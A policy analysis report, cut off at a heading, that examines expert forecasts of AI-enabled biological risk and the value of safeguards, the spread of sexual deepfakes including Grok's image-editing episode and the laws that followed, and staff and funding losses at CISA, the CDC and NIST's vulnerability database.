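The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate how much the risk of an epidemic would fall with better screening, since there have been no attacks of the kind screening is meant to prevent. Its 2025 study recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the main results.

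Participants estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates for 13 hypothetical advances in AI. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In another, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. For the influenza scenario, participants also estimated the risk with a set of safeguards in place.

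| What the experts assumed | Median estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with model safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The right comparison for the 0.4% is the 1.25% in the row above it, not the more widely quoted 1.5%. On those figures, the safeguards remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds. The AI's ability is the same in both rows, so the experts evidently thought that how society responds to a dangerous capability could matter almost as much as whether it exists.

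The estimate does not separate the reduction due to screening from the reduction due to the other safeguards. The safeguards included a requirement to keep the most advanced models' parameters private, protection against tricks that get round a model's refusals, and laws in major economies that required suppliers to screen customers and orders. Only the screening laws are adaptation, because the other two measures limit who can use the capability.

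The safeguards in the 0.4% scenario also don't exist yet. Developers keep releasing open-weight models that are months behind the best closed ones, and by late 2026 none of the three jurisdictions in the table above required every supplier to screen. It isn't clear how effective the experts assumed screening would be. A law that produced checks like those in the 2024 audit would presumably achieve much less than one that stopped most dangerous orders.

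### What expert forecasts can establish

Estimates of such rare events are almost impossible to check. If the true risk were 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97%. If it were 1.5%, five times as high, the chance would still be 86%, so a decade without one would barely help anyone decide between the two estimates.

The same kinds of people have a mixed record on questions that do get answered. Most participants in the 2025 study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the research group SecureBio then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025.

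Forecasters later made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. Before the trial in which AI did not measurably help beginners, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the outcome. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast that 40% of the beginners with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 16% among the generalist forecasters. The actual figure was 5%. There were only 17 virologists, so their larger error may be partly chance, but knowing the subject did not guarantee a good forecast.

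That survey also casts doubt on the 1.5%. The higher estimate was conditional on AI matching the virologists on the test, which had already happened by the time of the survey. Yet the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different participants, so the results don't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but they do suggest that AI passing a written test seemed more alarming as a distant possibility than after it had happened.

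One reason may be that a conditional forecast reflects both what the condition would cause and what else it suggests about the world. Forecasters asked to imagine that AI beats virologists several years early may infer that AI is advancing quickly in every respect, and raise their estimates for that reason. Likewise, if all governments have made screening compulsory, they probably take biosecurity seriously in other ways, so the drop to 0.4% may partly reflect those other measures.

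Individual estimates also varied widely around the medians. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Few forecasters changed their estimates much after learning the trial's result. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range narrowed, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, which could have brought their estimates closer together without making them more accurate.

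Screening may also be unable to reduce some of the baseline risk. The later survey counted accidents, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory, as human-caused. If participants in the 2025 study did the same, part of their 0.3% estimate reflects accidents by legitimate researchers, whose orders a supplier should approve.

The forecasts are useful for deciding whether to fund screening. Taken literally, the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year, because each epidemic in the question kills more than 100,000 people. If the experts overstated the benefit tenfold, the figure would still be 85, and a pandemic could kill millions. That supports moderate spending on screening even if the exact percentages are unreliable. But a government can't use the forecasts to decide whether its next million would do more good in screening, vaccines or model safeguards, because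 the experts estimated only the combined effect of the safeguards.

Forecasters would provide better evidence if they estimated the effect of each safeguard separately, at a stated level of performance. For instance, researchers could ask them how the risk would change if nine in ten suppliers, rather than two in 38, stopped a realistic dangerous order. NIST's tests could then show which of those rates the United States is closer to.

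## Sexual deepfakes: misuse that came before any law

DNA suppliers began checking orders before anyone was known to have killed people with synthetic DNA, but with sexual deepfakes the misuse came first. A sexual deepfake is an image or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act without that person's consent. People began making them in late 2017, as soon as face-swapping software worked on a home computer. The first US state law against them took effect about a year and a half later. Congress took more than seven years to act, and the European Union's ban on the tools used to make them began to apply in December 2026.

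### From face swaps to a text prompt

In December 2017 the technology site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was posting pornographic videos that replaced the performers' faces with those of actresses. The user needed only free machine-learning software and pictures from the internet. Within weeks, someone had turned the method into an app for people who couldn't program. Reddit banned the forum where people shared the videos in February 2018, but the videos moved to other sites.

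The length of the misuse lag depends on what counts as the first demonstration. The lag was more than a year if counted from 2016, when academic researchers showed that software could change a speaker's facial expressions in a video. But most people first saw free face-swapping software at work in the abusive videos themselves, so the lag for that capability was about zero.

The company Deeptrace counted 7,964 deepfake videos online in December 2018 and 14,678 the following autumn. It classed 96% of the later group as pornographic. The count left out still images and anything shared privately.

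Each new tool then reduced the work of making a sexual deepfake. DeepNude, an app from June 2019, turned a photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its creator withdrew it within days of the first press coverage, but copies kept circulating. Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, followed in August 2022, and users could train it further to produce pornography. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues listed sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse among the harms that open-weight models had caused. Customers of "nudify" services only have to upload a photo.

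Schoolchildren were soon using these services on each other. In September 2023, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys they knew had made and shared fake nudes of them. A youth court later gave 15 of the boys a year's probation.

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, brought the ability to a major social network, Musk's platform X. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X users received a feature for altering real photos, which could remove people's clothes or put them in sexual poses. Users only had to type a request, and the result appeared publicly.

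| Date | Event | Time since December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Motherboard reports the first face-swapped videos | 0 |
| July 2019 | Virginia's ban takes effect | 1 year 7 months |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion comes out | 4 years 8 months |
| September 2023 | The Almendralejo case | 5 years 9 months |
| May 2025 | President Trump signs the Take It Down Act | 7 years 5 months |
| December 2025 | Grok's photo-editing feature appears on X | 8 years |
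| May 2026 | US platforms must remove images on request | 8 years 5 months |
| December 2026 | The EU ban on nudification tools begins to apply | 9 years |

### Why people misused the tools at once

Someone who wants to make a sexual deepfake needs a photo of the victim, and most people have put photos of themselves online, whereas Aum Shinrikyo needed a dangerous strain of bacteria, a laboratory and skills that its members lacked. The maker doesn't have to order anything from a supplier who could refuse, or get past any defence of the victim's. In terms of the formula for harm, nearly every attempt succeeds, so the number of victims depends mostly on how many people try.

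Many people are willing to make or share sexual deepfakes. In a 2024 survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries by Rebecca Umbach, a researcher at Google, and colleagues, 1.8% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share them. In a survey of young Americans by Thorn, a child protection charity, 2% admitted to making them. Even these small shares imply millions of willing people, whereas there are only two known attempts by non-state groups to make and spread airborne biological agents. The motives are also ordinary, such as sexual curiosity, bullying, revenge and money.

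In the early years, people who made sexual deepfakes had little to fear because they could stay anonymous and, in most places, no law clearly applied. Victims had to find the images, ask each site to remove them and explain them to employers or classmates. A company that loses money to hackers has a reason to pay for better security, but the people who profited from deepfake tools had no similar reason to prevent abuse because it didn't harm them.

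### How many victims there are

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and assesses images of child sexual abuse, examined one dark-web forum for a month in 2023. Users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there, and the charity's analysts judged nearly 3,000 of them illegal under UK law. The charity confirmed two AI-generated abuse videos in the first half of 2024 and 1,286 in the first half of 2025. More public reports or more searching by analysts could explain part of that rise, but are unlikely to explain a 600-fold increase, especially as video generators improved greatly in the same year.

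Smaller increases are harder to interpret. South Korean police recorded 180 sexual deepfake cases in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. In August 2024, a scandal over Telegram groups that shared fake nudes of pupils and students led to a police crackdown, which gave victims a reason to come forward. If the share of victims who went to the police had tripled, for example, abuse would have slightly more than doubled.

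Surveys avoid this problem because they also reach victims who never reported anything. In the ten-country survey, 2.2% of adults said they had been victims. Of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 whom Thorn surveyed in late 2024, 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, found that 15% of high-school students knew of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school. That last figure is a poor measure of the number of victims, because hundreds of students can hear about a single case. All three surveys miss people who don't know a fake of them exists.

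The Grok episode gave outsiders an unusual chance to count, since the chatbot posted its images in public.

| Who counted | Material | Dates | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million Grok images | 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million images |
| The New York Times | 525,000 images posted by Grok | 1 to 7 January | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, extended to nine days |
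| AI Forensics | 50,000 posts mentioning Grok | 25 December to 1 January | 53% with people in "minimal attire" |

The New York Times (2026) describes the methods behind the first two counts, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the 1.8 million figure. Computer Weekly reported the third count, in which 81% of the scantily dressed people appeared to be women. The totals differ partly because the Times counted only women, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, also counted men and children.

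The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated from them that Grok had made more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The way the group classified images is a bigger source of doubt. It used AI to help sort them, and it did not examine the original photos or the users' requests or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million may therefore show adults who edited pictures of themselves.

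Later accounts have made the estimate sound firmer than it is. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), for example, refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. The group's figure was an estimate of how many sexualised images appeared to show children, and some of those may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Even a much lower total would be a lot of abuse for one feature in eleven days.

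### Why the law took years

Many American states already had laws against "revenge porn" in 2017, but legislators had written them for real images. A deepfake usually puts the victim's face on another body, so it was unclear whether those laws applied. Defamation law was little help when the person who posted a video openly called it fake. Virginia resolved the uncertainty by extending its revenge porn offence to falsely created images. California instead gave victims the right to sue, which helps only if they can identify who made the image.

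Virginia's amendment was simple, so the difficulty of drafting can't explain why other legislatures took so long. The harm was hard for officials to see because victims complained one at a time to schools, websites or police stations, few of which kept a tally. WannaCry, by contrast, disrupted 80 hospital organisations in a day, and the health service could count the cancelled appointments. Early lawmakers also worried about other uses of deepfakes. In 2019, Texas banned those meant to influence elections, the same year that Deeptrace found that nearly all deepfake videos were pornographic.

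Platforms had little legal reason to act. Since 1996, US law has largely protected them from liability for what their users post, with an exception for copyright. In 2024, researchers at the University of Michigan showed the effect of that exception by posting 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X. They reported half as copyright violations and half as nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but after three weeks it had removed none of the others.

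Companies that run nudify services can register in one country, host their sites in another and sell to customers anywhere. A regulator may then have to identify the owner before it can impose a fine, and a site that loses its hosting can reopen elsewhere.

Even where laws applied by the time of the Grok episode, enforcement was slow. Platforms in Britain had been required to protect users from illegal intimate images since March 2025, nine months before the feature appeared. The communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a case against X on 12 January 2026. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows the case still open in mid-October, with no finding. By then, Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

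Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, defended the regulator's pace to MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). Ofcom had added 450 people for online safety and spent a year and a half writing codes of practice, because it needs a code before it can measure a company's conduct against it. Cheshire said that Grok's ability to undress people "just appeared" and that Ofcom did not know what the chatbot had done until it investigated. This is a fair account of how regulators work, but fake nudes had been a known problem for eight years, and X could have tested whether the feature would make them before launching it.

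British law also has a gap. The Online Safety Act treats an AI image on social media like any other post, as the law firm Katten explains, but it doesn't cover some chatbots that talk to only one user at a time. Ofcom can therefore fine X over a fake nude in a public reply, but according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, it can't investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images.

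The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to look for and reduce risks in its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. The European Commission had still not decided its case against X in early December 2026. Vergnolle therefore asks whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce the ones it has. Enforcement would probably have been enough for X, but the duty to assess such risks applies only to very large platforms. Most nudify sites are far too small to be covered, so another law was needed to reach them.

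### Which responses reduced the harm

The Take It Down Act, a form of avoidance, made it a federal crime in the United States to publish real or AI-generated intimate images without consent, according to Mondaq. South Korean police arrested 682 people over sexual deepfakes in 2024, about 80% of them teenagers. The arrests show that police can find offenders, but not whether others were deterred. Teenagers may not know the law or expect anyone to enforce it, so a clear warning at school might deter more of them than a longer sentence would.

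A platform can stop a removed image from spreading further by computing its hash and blocking later uploads that match. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, recommends this, according to the National Law Review. Hash matching cannot block the first upload, and a victim's classmates may all have seen the picture before the platform removes it.

Since 19 May 2026, US platforms that host users' posts have had to remove a nonconsensual intimate image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request, or risk a penalty of $53,088 per violation (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026). The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints on the same day and was still encouraging victims to use it in September (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). If platforms obey, removal will be much faster than in the Michigan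 test, where three weeks passed without action. Researchers could measure the improvement by repeating that test now that the duty applies. This remedy doesn't reach copies on people's phones or, in practice, images in private group chats.

The quickest change in 2026 came from restricting the tool. X limited Grok's editing feature to paying users on 9 January and blocked it from undressing people on 14 January, 16 days after the launch. Ofcom had opened its case two days before the second change, but X was also facing intense public criticism, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of a fine contributed. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the new restrictions but kept its case open. The fix was incomplete. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app continued to undress people. Some images that users had already made also stayed up, and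 in mid-January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still accessible.

The EU ban applies the same approach to every provider. According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), companies may not offer an AI system in the EU unless it has adequate safeguards against producing such material, such as software that detects abuse. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global turnover. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudify sites were still online on the afternoon of the first day. The only one that seemed to have gone was under Estonian law. Most of these businesses therefore did not close in advance to avoid a fine, though a first-day check can't show whether the ban will work.

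The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, over six million of them from the EU. Blocking all EU visitors would remove about a sixth of their traffic. In an earlier case, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024. Those sites had received 200 million visits in six months, or about 33 million a month, and ten of the 16 had gone offline by mid-2025. The two groups of sites differ, so the figures can't establish a trend, but customers evidently still had many sites to choose from in late 2026.

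Action against the businesses that nudify sites depend on might do more than fines, because an anonymous operator can ignore a foreign fine but can't easily replace an app store or a card network. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of these tools, and British courts can order payment companies and advertisers to stop serving a platform. People who run an open-weight model on their own computer don't need these businesses, though they do need more skill than a nudify site's customers.

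In their research agenda from Singapore, Bengio and colleagues consider the science in this area comparatively mature. Developers can already filter abusive material out of training data, and protection is limited mainly because companies haven't adopted common safeguards. The harder technical problem is making safeguards that keep working after users modify an open-weight model. More warning would have helped less here than in most of the other cases, because X already had the means to prevent much of what Grok produced.

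### Objections to fast takedown

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal requirement. They argued that platforms won't have time to check whether a request is genuine and will therefore delete lawful material, including news photographs, satire and consensual pornography. The law protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, but gives the person who posted it no right to appeal. If the FTC penalised every failure, ignoring a request that the platform thinks has only a 5% chance of being valid would carry an expected penalty of about $2,650, while deleting the image would cost almost nothing.

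Powerful people could exploit the law. In March 2025, President Trump told Congress he would use it for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. The groups also fear that companies will weaken encryption to search private messages.

Supporters reply that the law covers a narrow class of images, and that each request must identify the image and include a signature and a statement of good faith. They also argue that wrongly removing a lawful post does less harm than leaving a fake nude up, because the poster can usually publish it again elsewhere, while the victim can't undo weeks of strangers looking at the image. That argument is convincing for private individuals, who make up most of the victims in the surveys. It is weaker for a picture that matters to a political dispute, where a delay of a few days can have the same effect as a ban.

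Another objection to laws against the tools is that they can be too broad. Minnesota banned nudification technology in 2026, and xAI sued in July to block the law. Masnick (2026), who edits the technology blog Techdirt, strongly dislikes both the apps and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. He thinks people should shun those who use such apps, and that a badly drafted ban doesn't help establish that norm. The EU's approach partly avoids the problem of breadth because a general image editor stays legal if its maker adds safeguards, but courts must still decide which safeguards are adequate.

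Congress could make takedowns under the Take It Down Act safer by adding two protections from American copyright law, which also leads platforms to remove material quickly. Copyright law lets the person who posted the material contest its removal, and it makes people who knowingly file false claims liable for damages. Neither protection would slow removal, since a platform would still take the image down first and consider any appeal afterwards.

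## Loss of response capacity in US cyber and health agencies, 2025 to 2026

The duty to remove fake intimate images within 48 hours has little effect unless the Federal Trade Commission has the staff to enforce it. Many other defences against misused technology depend on public agencies. In 2025 the United States cut staff and funding at two of the most important: CISA, which helps organisations withstand cyberattacks, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which responds to disease outbreaks. These losses are easy to show, but it is much harder to show how far the agencies' work suffered. The best-documented failure, at a government database of software flaws, began a year before the cuts.

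### Cyber defence in late 2026

Nearly 1,000 people, about a third of CISA's workforce, resigned or lost their jobs after President Trump took office in January 2025, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) described a plan for larger cuts of about 1,300 people, including contractors.

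In June 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said CISA was "about half-staffed" and promised to refill about 600 posts. By September the agency had chosen about 250 recruits, who were waiting for security clearances (Smalley 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). They would replace about a quarter of the people who had left. But the White House's budget proposal for 2027 would cut nearly 900 more posts and over $700 million.

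CISA has had no confirmed director since January 2025. The first acting director of 2026 lost the role in February after a series of scandals. In November, Starks (2026) wrote in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* that no nominee was in sight, though the current acting director had won praise. Meanwhile, Geller (2026) reports in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that the agency is finishing a rule on reporting cyberattacks and setting up a new structure for working with industry. In October it began a yearlong review of its services.

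CISA also pays for the CVE catalogue, the shared list of numbered security flaws. In April 2025 its contract with MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the catalogue, came within about a day of expiring before CISA extended it. Security tools around the world use these numbers to tell whether two warnings concern the same flaw, so a long interruption would have caused confusion well beyond the United States. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that critics called the programme a single point of failure and that CISA has since proposed a new framework for running it. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal to write CISA's responsibility for the catalogue into law.

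A third support for cyber defence is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they tell the government or each other about attacks. A bank that spots a new attack can therefore warn its competitors without asking lawyers whether the warning counts as collusion. The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress renewed it on 12 November. It lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). A renewal signed on 3 February applied retroactively to the original expiry date.

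After another short extension, the law was due to expire on 11 December 2026. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years but the Senate version would not. The administration supports a simple renewal. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee and wants any long renewal to limit how officials may press social media companies to remove posts.

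State and local governments lost federal support for a network that warns them of attacks and helps them respond. The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs the network, paid more than $1 million a month to keep services going for over 19,000 organisations, then moved to a system funded by members, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. The service survived, but towns, schools and public hospitals now pay for it instead of the federal government. Those that can't afford the fee probably have some of the weakest defences.

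### Cuts in public health

The CDC had about 13,000 employees in early 2025. In April the health department sent dismissal notices to about 2,400 of them, then reinstated more than 400 in June. It sent about 1,300 more notices in October, during a government shutdown, and withdrew roughly 700 within days because it had sent them by mistake. Some of those had gone to the "disease detectives" who investigate outbreaks. The law that ended the shutdown in November cancelled the remaining October dismissals.

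Congress also kept the CDC's 2026 funding close to its 2025 level, although the White House had asked for a very deep cut. The funding was part of the February 2026 spending law that renewed the information-sharing law. Even with stable funding, an agency needs years to replace an experienced laboratory team.

The government also gave up some of its capacity to make vaccines quickly. In May 2025 it cancelled awards to Moderna, worth up to $766 million, for vaccines against bird flu and other possible pandemic strains. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, so a manufacturer can start designing one as soon as scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence. For most flu vaccines, manufacturers still have to grow the virus in eggs, which takes months. A faster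 vaccine would help against a biological attack as well as a natural outbreak.

Other funders replaced only part of this funding. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, offered Moderna up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of its bird flu vaccine. The US government put $500 million into an older method, based on whole inactivated viruses, which it hopes will protect against many strains at once. That would be valuable if it works, but the method is slower to adapt to a new virus.

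On 22 January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization (WHO), a year after President Trump gave notice. It had been the largest government donor, and the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. The United States can still exchange information with individual countries, but it gave up its formal place in the body through which governments report outbreaks. California joined the WHO's outbreak response network that month, and several western states had already formed an alliance to issue joint vaccine advice.

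### The administration's case for cutting

In its 2026 budget proposal, the White House argued that CISA should return to its core work of protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure, and that some of its offices duplicated other programmes. Republicans also accused the agency of suppressing conservative opinions through its work on misinformation. The Biden administration denied that this work had limited free speech and said the work had already ended.

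The health department similarly said it wanted to save money, merge overlapping offices and return the CDC to its core task of dealing with epidemics. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said mRNA vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections. Their protection against mild infection does fade quickly, but the Covid-19 vaccines greatly reduced severe illness and death, so this is a weak reason to abandon mRNA vaccines for pandemics. The order to leave the WHO cited the organization's handling of Covid-19, its failure to reform and what the president considered unfairly high American payments.

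Some of the complaints about duplication are correct. CISA and NIST, the standards agency, both add information to the records of new flaws. Auditors counted at least 21,000 cases where both agencies had done the same work on the same flaw, which cost NIST about $200,000. That is far less than the proposed cut of more than $700 million, though the $200,000 covers only one activity. Overlap can also be useful. CISA started its own analysis in May 2024, when NIST's had nearly stopped, so part of the work continued.

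The argument about mission creep is hard to apply to the functions that were weakened, such as warning a hospital that criminals are in its network, which has nothing to do with policing opinions online. The promise by the administration's own secretary to refill 600 posts is good evidence that the cuts went further than even their supporters found useful.

### Money that leaves when the emergency ends

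People in public health call the usual funding pattern "panic and neglect". An emergency frightens legislators into spending. Once the emergency ends, the money looks wasted, because a prepared agency has few visible results in a year without one.

Over two decades, funding for the CDC's main grant for state and local emergency preparedness rose after crises and fell between them. Congress raised it to about $940 million a year after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. By 2020, the year Covid-19 arrived, it had fallen to $675 million, about half its earlier value after inflation. It rose again after the pandemic, to $735 million in 2023. The Associated Press and Kaiser Health News also counted at least 38,000 jobs lost at state and local health departments between 2008 and 2020.

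In March 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services cancelled about $11 billion in pandemic-era grants, saying the pandemic was over. State and local health departments had also been using the money for laboratories, disease tracking and vaccinations against other illnesses. Dallas County cancelled more than 50 vaccination clinics while a measles outbreak was spreading elsewhere in Texas. Courts later blocked the grant cancellations in many of the states that sued.

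The cycle of neglect in quiet years doesn't explain all of the 2025 cuts. CISA lost staff while cyberattacks were frequent, because of a political dispute and a general campaign to shrink the government. A fund that Congress can't easily divert in quiet years would help against neglect, but it would not protect an agency whose critics want it smaller.

### What one employee knew

Since late 2022, CISA has warned organisations when criminals appear to be preparing a ransomware attack on them. It relies on tips from security companies and researchers who see the early stages of an intrusion. Cybersecurity Dive reported that one employee, David Stern, sent all the warnings. In late 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ordered him to take a job at the federal disaster agency in Boston or resign. He resigned on 19 December.

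This was the loss of one post out of thousands, but the tips came through informal groups whose members knew and trusted Stern. One person familiar with the programme said those relationships "won't be portable to someone new". CISA said the programme was continuing, and it was reportedly preparing several people to take over. Having several people would be safer in the long run, because the old arrangement would have failed just as badly if Stern had fallen ill. The sources who described the damage were anonymous and sympathetic to Stern, so their claim that the programme depended entirely on these contacts may be too strong.

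CISA sent more than 1,200 warnings in 2023, and 2,131 in 2024 by November, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In August 2025, Stern put the total since the warnings began at 4,300. Subtracting the earlier years leaves at most about 970 for the first seven or eight months of 2025, or 120 to 140 a month, compared with more than 190 a month in 2024. So the pace had apparently dropped by about a third before Stern left. Staff cuts could explain the drop, but so could fewer tips or fewer attacks in preparation. CISA does not appear to have published a comparable figure for 2026.

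CISA estimated that the warnings had saved victims more than $9 billion, or about $2 million per warning. The estimate depends on guesses about what the criminals would have done next, but even if the true figure were a hundredth as large, the programme would have been worth far more than one salary.

The CDC provides a clearer case of a service that stopped when its staff left. In March 2025 Milwaukee asked the agency for help with lead poisoning among children in the city's schools. The CDC refused in early April because it had just dismissed the specialists who did this work. It brought the lead team back in June. Lead poisoning does not involve a dual-use technology, but a city with an unexplained outbreak would ask for help in much the same way and might not be able to wait two months.

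Senior staff left too. When the White House dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, in August 2025, several of the agency's leading scientists resigned in protest. They included Daniel Jernigan, who had worked at the CDC for three decades and led its centre for emerging infections. Written records can't replace all of that experience, as was also true in the American and Soviet weapons programmes.

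### More flaws than analysts can process

NIST adds details to new CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database, such as a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. A hospital's security tools can then check automatically whether the hospital uses any of those products. Without the list, an employee has to check manually or the hospital has to buy the information elsewhere.

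This work almost stopped in February 2024, when NIST's contract for analysts lapsed. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports that a larger company had bought the contractor in 2021, which made the contractor ineligible for a contract reserved for small businesses. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022 but had no replacement until May 2024, and the new analysts were not fully trained until November. CISA had also stopped its annual contribution of nearly $3.8 million, about half of the database's funding. All of this happened under the Biden administration, before the cuts of 2025.

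NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The auditors found that it had no plan for doing so and could not have done it even with a full team.

| Flaws per month | Number |
|---|---|
| Needed to clear the backlog by September 2024 | About 6,200 |
| Possible with every analyst trained and assigned to the work | About 5,300 |
| Average that NIST processed in 2025 | About 3,500 |
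| Newly published, mid-September to mid-November 2026 | Roughly 15,000 |

The last row comes from two counts of flaws published in 2026. O'Flaherty counts more than 67,000 by mid-September and gives a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) shows that the total had passed that forecast by 18 November. Much of this growth comes from people using AI to search for flaws.

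NIST processed nearly 42,000 security flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). Its backlog still grew, from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. The volunteers who maintain open-source software are also working harder than ever and falling further behind.

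In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw. It now prioritises a few groups, including those in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. The Record reported that NIST moved older flaws in the backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled" unless they met the new criteria. This makes the backlog look smaller even though the flaws that were moved have not been analysed.

The new policy is still sensible, because attackers use only a small share of published flaws. But it depends on NIST recognising the dangerous ones early, and NIST admitted that its rules "may not catch every potentially high-impact CVE". NIST was already supposed to prioritise flaws that CISA had listed as exploited. The auditors looked at 226 of these, listed between February 2024 and December 2025, and found that in 34% of cases NIST had not added its analysis within one working day, the limit they thought reasonable.

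More money would help NIST, but it could also use its existing money better. Auditors who independently scored the same flaws reached identical results only 12% of the time, so NIST could often accept someone else's score without losing much. The auditors estimated that doing so would free about $800,000 over two years. The product lists are harder to replace. CISA stopped making them in December 2024 because they took so long, and NIST is now the only government source. In August 2026, NIST asked the public for ideas on rebuilding the database for a time when AI finds most flaws, as Poireault (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*.

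### Users and partners who stop relying on an agency

An agency's advice protects only the people who follow it, and its warnings depend on information from others. A loss of trust can therefore reduce response capacity even if the agency's budget stays the same.

The auditors surveyed security professionals who had signed a 2024 open letter complaining about the database. Of those who answered, 75% said they relied on it less than before the backlog, and 90% were dissatisfied with how often NIST reported on its progress. People who sign a complaint are likely to be unhappier than most users, so these results can't be generalized to all users. But 80% of the same group said the database offered information they could not get elsewhere. They relied on it less because it was late and NIST told them little, and NIST could fix both problems.

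In surveys by KFF, a health research organisation, the share of Americans who trusted the CDC at least a fair amount for information about vaccines fell from 63% in September 2023 to 50% in September 2025. In June 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines, saying this was necessary to restore public confidence. Overall trust fell instead, largely because Democrats lost confidence while Republicans' trust was already low. The CDC's director was also dismissed in this period, so the surveys can't show how much either decision contributed.

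Trust matters in an emergency because the response depends on millions of people acting on advice, and it is among the better predictors of how countries fared against Covid-19. Trust is also slow to rebuild. A new government can restore the CDC's funding, but that will not win back everyone who stopped listening to the agency during the cuts.

### Whether the agencies perform worse

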